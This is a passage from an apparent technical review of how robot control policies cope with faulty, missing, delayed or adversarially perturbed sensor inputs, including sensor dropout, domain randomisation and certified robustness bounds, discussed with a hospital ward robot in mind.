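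d = (11.1 × 2.0 + 400 × 4.0) / 411.1 ≈ 3.95 m

The combined estimate is close to the laser reading, even though that reading is wrong. The estimate is almost two metres off, but the formula gives it a standard deviation of 0.049 m, which is lower than that of either sensor alone.

Weighting the two sensors equally would give 3.0 m, where there is neither a person nor a wall. A robot that only has to avoid collisions can use the shorter distance, 2.0 m, but it will stop whenever either sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there.

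A better model allows for the laser sometimes measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the software assumes a 10% chance that a laser reading is unrelated to the nearest obstacle and could lie anywhere within 10 m. The estimate then stays at about 2.0 m, because a camera with bell-shaped errors of 0.3 m would practically never be 2 m off. This works only if the camera's stated error is accurate. A runtime monitor can also use the gap between the readings as a warning.

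A learned policy seldom calculates variances, but it can make the same mistake. If the simulator contained no glass, the laser was always right in training, so the policy could learn to follow the laser whenever the two sensors conflict.

### Whether an extra sensor makes a policy more robust

An early study of reinforcement learning for indoor driving supports the common claim that more sensors help. Song, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning with Auxiliary Task for Obstacle Avoidance*, combined a flat laser scan with depth images, which cover obstacles above and below the laser's plane. Besides joining the features, they tried bilinear fusion, which multiplies every depth feature dᵢ by every laser feature lⱼ:

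fₖ = max(0, Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼₖ dᵢ lⱼ + bₖ)

A product is large only when both features are, so the network can easily represent a combination such as "clear at floor level, but blocked at table height". The team also made the network estimate the robot's own speed as an extra exercise during training. They trained in one simulated room and tested in three other simulated settings. A run succeeded if the robot hit nothing for 300 steps (success rates in per cent):

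| Inputs and fusion | Office | Furnished rooms | Moving pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser only | 67.6 | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Depth only | 69.2 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Both, features joined | 76.8 | 73.6 | 70.8 |
| Both, bilinear fusion | 89.6 | 81.2 | 79.6 |
| Both, bilinear fusion and speed exercise | 94.4 | 87.2 | 83.6 |

In the office, using both sensors added about 8 points over the better single sensor, and the fusion method and the speed exercise added another 18. The way the network learned to use its sensors therefore mattered more there than the addition of a second one. Both sensors worked throughout, so the study tested the robot in new places but not with a failed sensor. The robot also drove through a real office and meeting room, but Song and colleagues give no success rates for those runs.

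In the November 2026 study *Integrating Action Prefix Prediction and Alignment Across Modalities for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Cruz compared three methods in the robot simulator Webots. A small wheeled robot earned 10 points for each red ball it reached and lost 10 for a collision. It knew its own position and had a camera, with or without a laser scanner. The baseline learns to predict its future features one step after another. The two versions of the new method, IPR, predict each future step directly from the present one, and differ in how severely they crop the camera images during training. These are the average returns (total rewards) of five training runs:

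| Inputs | Baseline | IPR, severe cropping | IPR, mild cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, laser and position | 158.9 | 148.7 | 134.9 |
| Camera and position | 11.4 | 21.7 | 28.6 |

Without the laser, every method lost most of its return and the ranking reversed. A hospital that compared these methods with all sensors working would choose the one that did worst without a laser. The reversal is tentative, since Xu and Cruz did only five training runs per method and no significance test. They also trained a separate policy for each set of inputs, so the table does not show what happens when a laser fails during use. With only 51,000 steps of training, the camera-only policies may not have had time to learn to judge distance.

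Rasool, Pack and Ahmed (2026) tested a sensor that gets worse after training in *Why Does Sensor Depth Fail Learned Manipulation Policies?* They measured the faults of a real depth camera mounted on a robot arm's wrist and reproduced them in simulation, for imitation policies that pick up or stack cubes. Complete depth images raised success in picking up a cube by about ten percentage points over colour alone, and most of that gain remained at 20 times the camera's normal noise. But the real camera returned no depth for about 16% of its pixels, and missing pixels at that rate eliminated the gain even when the policy had trained with them.

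The software marked each hole in a validity map, and the policies apparently learned from these marks to ignore depth altogether. When Rasool and colleagues filled the holes with the nearest valid depth and marked every pixel as valid, most of the benefit came back. This complicates the advice to flag missing laser readings, since a policy can learn from the flags to ignore the sensor. Filling gaps is also risky for a ward robot, because if the missing pixels belong to a shiny drip stand, filling them with the depth of the wall behind would remove the stand from the depth image.

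Policies trained on complete depth data did worst when holes appeared in that data only during use. With one of the three image encoders, their success rate was 27 points lower than that of a policy that had never had depth data, and with another it was 14 points lower. The third encoder showed no clear difference.

A policy can also come to depend on a laser that it hardly needs. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026), Mahzarnia and Jamshidi used DAgger to train simulated robots with several networks, including one wired like a fruit fly's brain. The version of the fly network trained without a laser reached its goal in 95.2% of runs, and the version trained with one reached it in 96.6%, an insignificant difference. When the researchers turned off the second version's laser but left its cameras on, it reached the goal in 83.8% of runs and averaged 19.3 collisions per run, compared with 2.0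 for the version trained without a laser.

When both cameras failed, the laser raised the second version's success rate from 45.2% to 64.6%. With unfamiliar surface textures, it raised the success rate from 44.2% to 58.4%, but it lowered that of a differently wired network from 26.8% to 7.4% on the same textures. The simulated laser had no noise, and each result comes from a single training run.

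Hao and colleagues attribute such harm to inputs that the task does not need and that change from place to place. To avoid it, they train an imitation policy with and without each input and keep whichever version makes smaller errors on demonstrations from a second environment. In a ward robot, this method could remove the colour camera input and leave the robot driving well but unable to read room numbers.

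Duplicate sensors offer a more straightforward benefit. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) reports that a flying robot that suddenly lost part of its camera coverage reached its goal in 74% of runs with two cameras, 85% with three and 92% with four, while collisions fell from 15% to 5%. The benefit depends on the cameras failing independently. If each is out 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, two are out together only 0.01% of the time, but dimmed lights affect all four at once.

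### Evidence-gated regularization

A policy with several sensors should act only on those that are providing useful information at the moment. *Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways policies fail to do this.

An irrelevant sensor can disturb a policy. For example, a robot drives with a camera on its head while its two wrist cameras point at the floor. When someone puts objects on the floor, the robot stalls, although the view from its head has not changed. A policy can also fail to use its one remaining good sensor. For example, a robot reaches into a shelf for an object that is further back than usual. The shelf board hides the object from the head camera, and the robot stops even though a wrist camera still has the object in view.

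Evidence-gated regularization first gives each camera an evidence score for every moment of the training recordings. The score starts as the share of the image covered by the object to be handled. If that object is visible, the software adds 0.3 times the share covered by its destination, such as a bin. It then divides each camera's score by the highest score among the cameras, so the best camera always gets 1.

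For example, if the object covers 4% of the head camera's image and the bin covers 10%, the head camera's value is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.07. The left wrist camera sees only the object, which covers 2% of its image, so its value is 0.02. The right wrist camera sees neither, so its value is 0. Dividing each value by 0.07 gives evidence scores E of 1 for the head, 0.29 for the left wrist and 0 for the right wrist.

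Training then adds two penalties. Let v(o) be the policy's output for the complete observation o. The first penalty applies to a sensor m with a low score, and compares v(o) with the output when that sensor alone is corrupted:

max(0, (0.2 − E) / 0.2) × ‖v(o) − v(o, m corrupted)‖²

The second applies to a sensor with a high score, and compares v(o) with the output when only that sensor is intact:

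max(0, (E − 0.5) / 0.5) × ‖v(o) − v(o, all but m corrupted)‖²

In the example, the first penalty trains the policy to ignore corruption in the right wrist camera's images, and the second trains it to work with the head camera alone. Corruption means covering 30% to 80% of an image with rectangles of random noise. Neither penalty applies to the left wrist camera, and both are switched off when no camera shows the object. The total training loss is the ordinary imitation loss plus 0.2 times the first penalty and 0.1 times the second. The penalties add no computation once the policy is trained.

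Yang and colleagues applied this to π0.5, the VLA from the lighting tests, on 47 short household skills in simulation, with 20 runs of each. They also trained a version with random sensor dropout, which replaces randomly chosen inputs during training. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Task and working sensors | π0.5 | Random dropout | Evidence-gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, all intact | 42.3 | 40.0 | 40.9 |
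| Driving, only the useful camera intact | 15.5 | 15.5 | 37.3 |
| Handling objects, all intact | 12.5 | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Handling objects, irrelevant camera corrupted | 9.4 | 6.8 | 16.5 |
| Handling objects, one useful camera intact | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

The method more than doubled success in the last row, but it still failed in about 94% of runs. With corrupted cameras, the gains were statistically significant for handling objects but narrowly missed significance for driving, which is closer to ward work. The driving improvement looks large but comes from only four of the 11 skills.

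Success was much higher on real robots. A robot with two arms and three cameras did four tasks ten times in each condition. Its successes out of 40 rose from 21 to 36 with an irrelevant camera corrupted, from 10 to 29 with only one useful camera left, and from 12 to 34 with an unfamiliar object in view. A second robot, with one camera and two touch sensors, did two inspection tasks ten times each. Its successes out of 20 rose from 8 to 18 with only the useful touch sensor intact. With an unfamiliar object in view, they rose from 11 to 14, which could be chance. Ten trials per task and condition are too few to rank the individual tasks.

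The policy learned by imitation on all of these robots, but reinforcement learning does not prevent the first failure by itself. In simulated walking tasks, *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) found a policy that was highly sensitive to a sensor that gave no useful information. Training with random noise on that sensor taught the policy to ignore it.

The evidence score would need a different definition on a ward. It counts only the objects that the designer has listed as relevant to the task, but an unfamiliar object in a view scored as irrelevant might be a patient's foot. Designers would have to count every person as relevant, in every camera. The score also doesn't measure whether a sensor's reading is correct, so it offers no protection against a laser that measures through glass.

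### Switching sensors off during training

Sensor dropout is a simpler and older method. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced it for reinforcement learning on a simulated racetrack without other cars. The policy received position and speed data, laser scans and camera images. During training, the software repeatedly drew one of the seven possible combinations of at least one working sensor, and set the features of the others to zero. It then multiplied the remaining features by

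(number of features from all sensors) / (number of features from working sensors)

to keep the total signal at a similar level. If the camera supplies 96 features and the laser 32, losing the camera multiplies the laser's features by four.

At the start of training, the seven combinations of working sensors were equally likely. Each sensor worked in four-sevenths of the draws, but all three worked together in only one-seventh, so the policy got little practice in the condition that is normal in use. Its final score was slightly lower than that of a policy trained without dropout. When Liu and colleagues added noise to the sensors, the policy's score fell by 9.8%, compared with 51.7% for a system that switched between three single-sensor policies. This comparison does not separate the effect of dropout from the effect of using one joint policy.

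Training with dropout can reduce performance with intact sensors much more in imitation learning. In the table above, random dropout lowered success at handling objects from 12.5% to 7.5% when all sensors worked. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, found a larger drop on a real two-armed robot doing six tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a zip. With all sensors working, a policy trained without dropout succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, and one trained with random dropout succeeded in four.

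Their alternative measures how much attention the policy pays to images, motor currents and the written instruction, and drops whichever input currently gets the most. A further term in the training loss rewards an even spread of attention. This policy succeeded in 15 of 30 trials with all sensors working, and again in 15 when each planned chunk of movement had a 10% chance of having no camera images. The policy without dropout fell from 14 successes to two.

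The targeted policy did worse on the most delicate task, closing a zip. It never gripped the tab, while the ordinary policy closed the zip in three of five trials. Random dropout lacked the attention term, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference between targeted and random dropout comes from choosing the right sensor to drop. The experiment also tested only brief blackouts. These made both policies' commands jump, though less with targeted dropout, and a sudden jerk of a robot arm beside a bed is a hazard in itself.

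### Filling in for a missing camera

Software can estimate what a missing camera would have contributed, instead of relying on a policy trained to work without it. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided Retrieval with Soft Fusion for Robust Multimodal Imitation Learning* (Ismkhan and Bouchahcia, 2026) does this with a library of recorded demonstrations. A fixed encoder turns each camera view and the written instruction into 512 numbers. If one camera is missing, the software searches the library for recordings that match the remaining inputs and blends their numbers for the missing view. It then uses the completed description to find the most suitable demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains only the ranking of candidate demonstrations.

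Ismkhan and Bouchahcia tested the complete loss of either camera in three sets of LIBERO tasks. Their method's success rate ranged from 44% to 73%, while the best of five imitation-learning methods never exceeded 30%. There are no figures for intact cameras, so the drop in success from losing one is unknown.

The robot replays the chosen demonstration from beginning to end without checking its sensors again. This probably works so often because objects in the benchmark tend to be in familiar places, as the tests with hidden and moved targets also suggested. The method is unsuitable for driving on a ward, because a robot replaying a recorded movement can't stop for a patient who steps in front of it. Its first half, which estimates the missing view, could still provide input to a policy that reacts at every step.

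A policy can also use memory to cope with missing sensor readings. *MEMBOT* (2025) trains a memory encoder for intermittent readings separately from the policy that chooses the actions, so that several tasks can share the encoder. Its review of earlier work found few studies that focused mainly on sensor dropout.

### Sensors that disagree about time and position

Two accurate sensors can give conflicting positions for the same object if they measure at different moments. Suppose the robot turns at 45 degrees a second and its camera images arrive 100 milliseconds later than its laser scans. The robot turns 4.5 degrees in that time, so a person 3 m away appears about 24 cm to one side of where the laser detects them. The policy's input may then show one person as two, or attach the camera's "person" label to the bed next to them.

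A single laser scan also takes time. If the scanner turns ten times a second, the last beam leaves a tenth of a second after the first, and a robot driving at 1 m/s moves 10 cm in between. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi simulated a laser that measured all directions at once and left a realistic refresh rate for later work.

Software usually matches readings by their time stamps, which works only if the clocks agree. Two clocks whose speeds differ by 20 parts per million drift apart by 72 milliseconds in an hour and 1.7 seconds in a day. Regularly setting both to a common clock prevents this. The software can then correct an older reading for the robot's measured movement since it was taken. It can't correct for a person's movement this way, because it has no measurement of where the person has gone since.

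Calibration drift has a similar effect. To combine a camera with a laser, the software needs the position and angle of each. If a bed rail knocks the camera two degrees to one side, everything in its image shifts relative to the laser data by 10 cm at 3 m and 21 cm at 6 m. Technicians can tell drift from delay by stopping the robot when nothing around it is moving. An error caused by delay then disappears, while one caused by a crooked camera remains.

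Dropout may also offer some protection against shifted camera viewpoints. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports that, under such shifts, a policy for a simulated arm had a success rate of 11.4% when trained with dropout of the wrist camera only, and 43.8% when trained with dropout of either camera. A policy that can work without the main camera is presumably less affected when that camera has moved, although 43.8% is still far too low for practical use.

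### Records that change over hours

A few record inputs fit the same mathematics as sensor readings. A body temperature from four hours ago can go into a weighted average if the software lets its variance grow with age:

σ²(t) = σ₀² + q · t

where σ₀ is the thermometer's error, t is the time since the measurement, and q describes how fast temperatures change. The software must count the entry only once. A robot that makes ten decisions a second receives the same stored temperature 36,000 times in an hour. If it treats each copy as a new measurement, the apparent error shrinks by a factor of 190 while the value gets steadily more out of date.

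Most of the records a ward robot needs are not quantities that it can average. If one source puts a patient in bed 7 and another in bed 12, bed 9.5 is not a compromise. The software has to work with the probability that an entry is still true. At the earlier rate of one move per patient every three days, the chance that a patient is still in the same bed after t hours is

p = e^(−t/72)

If the connection to the record system has been down for 12 hours, this gives 85%. The robot then arrives at bed 12 and its camera shows that someone is in it. Suppose the bed would be occupied 95% of the time if the patient were still there, and 80% of the time if someone else had taken over the place. The probability that this is the right patient becomes

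0.85 × 0.95 / (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80) ≈ 0.87

An additional sensor corrects a record only if it measures what was recorded. The camera added only two percentage points, whereas a wristband scan would establish whether the record is correct.

Sensor dropout, which trains a policy with some inputs randomly removed, helps only when the remaining inputs can supply the missing information. A policy can learn to steer by laser when its camera fails, since both sense the space ahead. If the task list is missing, neither sensor can supply the destination, and the policy can at best learn to wait or ask. Designers can therefore keep the records outside the fusion network, in ordinary software that tracks the age of each entry, requests confirmation when an entry is too old, and gives the policy only a current destination.

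## Training policies to withstand altered inputs

Sensor dropout prepares a policy for missing inputs, but many changes on a ward alter inputs without removing them. An image may be darker, a distance wrong, or a room number an hour old. Designers can prepare a policy for these changes by altering its inputs during training. They can choose the alterations at random or search for the most damaging ones, and this choice also affects how the policy behaves when its inputs are unaltered.

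### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws new settings ξ for each training run, such as the brightness of the lamps, the camera's position, the laser's noise and the delay of the task list. Training then looks for the policy with the best average result over these draws:

max over π of E_ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

where J(π, ξ) is the expected sum of discounted rewards in a simulator with settings ξ. If the draws vary widely enough, the real ward should fall within the range the policy has practised.

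*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces visual randomization to 2017, when a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. By 2019, OpenAI had trained a robot hand to handle a real Rubik's Cube, using randomization ranges that widened automatically as the policy improved.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured what each kind of variation contributes, in more than 10,000 trials on a real robot. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, one of the VLAs from the lighting tests, by imitation on 100 simulated demonstrations per task and used no real data. The real tests varied the light, table covering, objects and positions. These are average success rates over five tabletop tasks:

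| What varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Wall and table textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and textures | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Varying the lighting alone added less than six percentage points, while varying the table height added 19. This may be partly because the simulated table and camera did not quite match the real ones, so a policy trained with one fixed geometry would reach for slightly wrong places in any light. Varying the lighting, table height and camera position together gave 30.8%, better than any single change.

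Jin and colleagues also tried resampling the settings at every step instead of once per run. This raised the success rate from 20.8% to 26.7% for camera position and from 15.4% to 21.0% for textures, but by less than one percentage point for lighting. A texture that changes at every step can't serve as a landmark, so the policy has to use the objects.

In one comparison, a policy trained only by imitation succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. After further training by reinforcement learning in a simulator, it succeeded in 33.4% of real trials when the simulator's settings were fixed and 42.8% when they were randomised. Most of the gain therefore came from reinforcement learning without randomisation. Practice at recovering from its own mistakes probably explains much of this, but the policy also had far more practice than 100 demonstrations provide, and the comparison does not separate the two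 effects.

As with rare collisions, the average can hide a failure. If one training run in a hundred takes place in a dark corridor, a policy that fails every such run has an average success rate only one percentage point lower, but on night duty it would fail on almost every trip. Designers can include dark corridors more often in training, and they should measure success in the dark separately.

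Ranges that are too wide can instead make a policy too cautious. The patient-care robot of January 2026 had about 7 cm of clearance on each side in a doorway. Suppose a designer lets the scanner's sideways position on the robot vary by up to 10 cm either way during training. The latest scan alone does not show where the scanner sits, so a policy that uses only that scan and steers for the apparent middle of the door hits a post in 30% of runs. With a large penalty for collisions, training favours a policy that stops in front of every door. The real scanner may be only a few millimetres out of place, in which case the robot stops at doorways it could pass through safely.

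Designers often choose the randomisation ranges by judgement. Some methods adjust them with data, for instance until simulated runs resemble real ones. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) also describes active randomisation, which searches for the settings that are hardest or most informative for the current policy. But a low success rate doesn't show which part of the image caused the policy's errors. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes finding the visual evidence behind each action and using it to guide changes to the training images. Theory offers limited help in choosing the ranges. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known guarantees for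 randomisation assume a finite list of actions, but a robot's speed and turning rate usually vary continuously.

### Augmented images, scans and records

Data augmentation alters the finished image, scan or record instead of the simulated scene, so it also works on recordings from real robots. The software might darken or blur an image while keeping the recorded action as the right answer. This takes little computing time, but darkening an image does not move its shadows, so RoHIL needed a video model to relight its recordings.

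When a training input is altered, the recorded action must still be right for the altered version. If the software mirrors an image, it must also swap left and right in the steering command. Turning images grey teaches a policy to ignore colour, which helps under amber night lamps but is harmful if the robot has to recognise a red warning light.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines both methods for a robot arm trained by reinforcement learning. The simulator draws from 920 lighting conditions and 957 textures, and the software then shifts colours, blurs images and turns some grey. The camera's position varies only slightly around its measured value, which avoids the doorway problem. The paper reports that randomisation significantly improved transfer to the real robot, though the team did not tune the ranges extensively.

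For night work, the training software should darken the camera image, blur it and add grain all at once. For a laser, it should remove groups of neighbouring beams, as a black trolley does, as well as scattered single beams. For records, it can delay entries or list a patient in the wrong bed. Altering records helps only if the reward depends on reaching the right patient and the robot has a way to check the record, such as asking for a wristband scan. Without such a check, following an unreliable list may still be the best the policy can do.

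Training with noise can make a policy more robust without worsening its performance on exact readings. Li (2020), in *Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple policies to balance a simulated pole on a cart. With one of three training algorithms, a policy trained under heavy noise kept 61% of the noise-free reward when tested under heavy noise, compared with 36% for one trained without noise. Both did equally well on exact readings. But balancing a pole has few conflicting demands. In Wisniewski and colleagues' noisy maze, training with noise helped one algorithm reach the goal more often but also doubled its crashes.

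### Memory, teachers and adaptation during use

A policy with memory can work out which setting it is in, whereas one without memory has to find a single behaviour that suits every setting in its training. For example, if a bed rail has knocked the camera two degrees to the left, the point the robot is driving towards appears two degrees to the right of the image centre whenever it drives straight. A policy with memory can therefore infer the error from a few seconds of images and wheel readings. To learn this, it needs training runs in which the camera's error stays fixed throughout, so redrawing the settings at every step could hinder it.

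The usual design is a recurrent network trained on many simulated settings. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes such policies adapting to new real manipulation tasks after a few trials. Memory also helps a policy cope with short gaps in its inputs, but the policy may not learn to use it well. In Mun and colleagues' crowd simulation, a longer history helped only slightly. Guiding the training with a network that had access to the complete map helped more.

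In teacher-student training, reinforcement learning first trains a teacher policy in a simulator, where the teacher receives the true state, including people the sensors can't detect. A student policy, which receives only realistic sensor readings, then learns to copy the teacher's actions in the situations the student itself reaches. The teacher learns faster because it doesn't have to interpret images, and only the student runs on the robot.

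The method has a weakness on wards, because a student can't copy a teacher's decision that depends on something the student can't sense. Suppose the teacher drives past a closed curtain at 1 m/s if nobody is about to come out and at 0.2 m/s if somebody is. Somebody is about to come out at 1% of curtains, but the student's sensors can't distinguish these from the rest. If training minimises the squared difference from the teacher's speed, the student learns the average, 0.992 m/s, and hardly slows. The teacher never needed a cautious way to pass a curtain, because its inputs always included whether somebody was about to come out.

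Designers can avoid this by training the student further with reinforcement learning, so that its own collisions reduce its reward. They can also give the true state only to the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) describes two policies for a humanoid robot. The critic and one policy receive the body's global position and speed, but the other policy does not. The team added noise to the policies' inputs but not to the critic's.

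A policy can adapt during use without changing its network's weights. In one common scheme, designers train a policy that receives a short code describing the true simulator settings. They then train a second network to estimate this code from the last few seconds of observations and actions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) contrasts methods that recognise changed conditions with domain adaptation, which mainly makes a policy's observations less sensitive to differences between simulation and reality.

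A robot can also keep updating its weights while it works. That is harder to justify near patients, because the hospital would soon be running an untested policy. The robot also has no reliable reward signal on the ward to show whether an update helped. If it adapts to a smeared lens, its performance may fall again once someone cleans the lens.

All these methods need the change to leave some trace in the inputs. A crooked camera does, but two swapped patient records need not.

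### The state-adversarial decision process

Random draws rarely produce the most harmful error. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) based a formal model on that error, called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the world is in state s, an imaginary opponent ν chooses an altered version, ν(s), from an allowed set B(s) and shows it to the policy. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the results of that action depend on the true state s. For a list of laser distances, B(s) might contain every list in which each distance is within 5 cm of its original value.

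The aim is the policy with the best result against its own worst opponent:

max over π of min over ν of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

with each action drawn from π(· | ν(s)) and ν(s) always in B(s). The model assumes that the policy would receive the full state if there were no opponent. A ward robot never does, so designers have to apply the idea to clean observations instead, and the theory then holds only approximately.

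Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show how this aim can produce excessive caution. The best ordinary policy earns a total reward of 100 without an opponent but 0 with one, because the opponent can always make it take the wrong action. A policy that acts at random earns 50 in both cases because it ignores its inputs. They also prove that sometimes no policy based on the current input alone is best from every starting state.

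### The bound at a discount factor of 0.99

Zhang and colleagues then limit how much value a policy can lose. Let V(s) be the expected total from state s without an opponent, and Ṽ(s) the total against the worst one. For every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D, with α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R

R is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. D is the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and measures how far the opponent can shift the policy's action probabilities. If a policy brakes with probability 10% on the clean input and 13% on the altered one, and otherwise drives on, the distance is 0.03.

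With γ = 0.99, γ / (1 − γ)² is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900, so α = 19,802 R. But no policy can lose more than 200 R, because the total always lies between −100 R and +100 R. The bound is therefore useful only if D is below 200 / 19,802, or about 1%. For a policy whose speed command varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, this requires that no allowed input shift the mean by more than 2.5 mm/s. With γ = 0.999, which suits a one-minute delivery better, D has to be below 0.1%.

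The constant is also about 1% too small, which makes no practical difference. The proof uses a theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam and colleagues, 2017) but omits a factor of 1 / (1 − γ) from the theorem's first term. Restoring it gives α = 2R / (1 − γ)², or 20,000 R.

A sharper formula would not help much either. If each step carries a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, after which every step brings the largest penalty instead of the largest reward, the expected loss is about 100 R, half of the largest possible loss. To guarantee a smaller loss, a bound would have to include details of the task itself, especially how often the robot can recover from a wrong move. Zhang and colleagues' result is useful mainly because it gives training the target of keeping the action probabilities steady within B(s).

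### Training against the worst allowed input

Plain adversarial training feeds the policy harmful inputs and otherwise proceeds as usual. Zhang and colleagues found that this often made training unstable. Their alternative trains on ordinary inputs and adds a penalty for actions that change too much. For a policy whose action has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

κ · ½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / σ²

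where κ sets its weight. They tested both methods on simulated walking bodies, using the PPO algorithm. These are the average total rewards over 50 runs, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks:

| Simulated body | Training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Ordinary | 3,168 | 734 |
| Hopper | Plain adversarial | 174 | 42 |
| Hopper | With penalty | 3,704 | 1,224 |
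| Walker2d | Ordinary | 4,620 | 914 |
| Walker2d | Plain adversarial | −11 | −12 |
| Walker2d | With penalty | 4,487 | 2,076 |
| Humanoid | Ordinary | 5,271 | 884 |
| Humanoid | Plain adversarial | 234 | 98 |
| Humanoid | With penalty | 6,401 | 4,690 |

The penalty more than doubled the reward under attack on Walker2d and reduced the normal reward by about 3%. On the humanoid, it increased both rewards.

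For a fixed policy, finding the opponent that alters its inputs most harmfully is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the rewards reversed. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) therefore trains the policy and the opponent in turn. *TCRL* (2026) trains against perturbations that are linked from one time step to the next and adds a limit on unsafe behaviour. Linked errors are closer to ward conditions, where a mismeasured trolley usually stays mismeasured for several seconds.

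### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate is a mathematical proof that a policy is robust to every perturbation in the allowed set, whereas a test covers only the attacks someone tried.

One method propagates bounds through the network, starting with a range for each input and computing the range of values each layer can produce. Suppose two laser distances are 1.0 m and 2.0 m, each uncertain by 0.1 m, and a unit in the network computes max(0, 2d₁ − d₂ + 0.3). Its lowest possible value is 2 × 0.9 − 2.1 + 0.3 = 0, and its highest is 2 × 1.1 − 1.9 + 0.3 = 0.6. The next layer uses the range 0 to 0.6 as input, and the calculation continues layer by layer until it gives a range for the action.

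These ranges are often too wide because simple versions of the calculation treat values as independent even when they depend on the same input. If two units both output d₁ and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this extra width can make the final range useless, so researchers use tighter approximations and train networks for which those approximations work well.

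Zhang and colleagues trained a policy this way to play the video game Pong and proved that changing each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range would not alter any of its actions. Changes of that size made an ordinary policy fall from the best possible score to the worst. In another game, Road Runner, they could prove this for only 47.5% of the actions.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes an older system, CARRL, that picks the action whose value has the highest guaranteed lower bound. If driving on is worth between −5 and 10 and slowing down is worth between 3 and 6, CARRL slows down.

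Random smoothing treats the network as a black box. The software adds fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every input, in training and in use, and measures the success rate p of this noisy policy over many simulated runs. However an opponent alters the inputs, the success rate then stays at or above

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε / σ )

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The budget ε covers the whole run: it is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, across all inputs and steps.

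For a policy with 30 laser distances, σ = 10 cm and a success rate of 95%, the guaranteed success rate is 74% if an opponent may falsify one reading by 10 cm. But a one-minute trip has 600 steps and therefore 18,000 readings. If each is wrong by 1 mm, ε is 13.4 cm and the guarantee drops to 62%. At 2 mm, it drops to 15%. Errors this small would hardly affect a real robot, but the guarantee must also cover an opponent who makes a single error of size ε at the worst moment. The guarantee also applies only to the simulated wards in which the engineers measured the success rate.

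Recent work tries to raise the guarantees. Li and colleagues trained policies to avoid variable results as well as low ones, in simulated control tasks and a machine-replacement problem. The guaranteed minimum generally rose with moderate caution but fell with too much. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues removed connections from networks that controlled simulated walking bodies. They report up to 25% higher certified robustness while keeping at least 95% of normal performance. Their theorem shows that removing connections from a finished network never worsens a bound on the loss, but the actual loss can still grow, so the result is weaker than the title suggests. The bound also contains Zhang and colleagues' constant α, so at γ = 0.99 it can fall by 25% and still exceed the largest possible loss.

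### Why dimmed lights and curtains fall outside

Certificates for policies usually cover small numerical changes to each input. A certificate for a policy that plays Pong, for example, allowed each pixel value to change by 1. Changes in lighting can be much larger. If the light halves and the camera does not compensate, a pixel value of 200 drops to 100.

Enlarging the allowed set does not solve this. Suppose a trolley has a pixel value of 80 and the floor behind it 160. If every pixel may change independently by up to 40, the opponent can set both to 120, making the trolley indistinguishable from the floor. A policy that is safe against every image in that set has to treat clear floor as a possible trolley, so it can hardly move. Dimming is far more restricted because it scales all the pixels together. A certificate for a single brightness factor is possible in principle, but it would not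 cover the blur, grain and uneven shadows of a ward at night.

A drawn curtain is a different problem from an altered input because the camera image is correct. A policy can also be certified to keep the same action under small input changes and still choose the wrong action.

Newer definitions address some of these limits. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (2026) criticises giving every input the same fixed budget, often chosen by trial. It calculates a separate budget for each input and state from how much reward the designer is willing to lose. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) examines how far the link between states and observations can change before a policy's value drops by more than a set amount. In its main version, the opponent's chosen change stays in place, which makes it a closer match for a new glass partition than flickering noise would be.

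### Worst cases or natural variation

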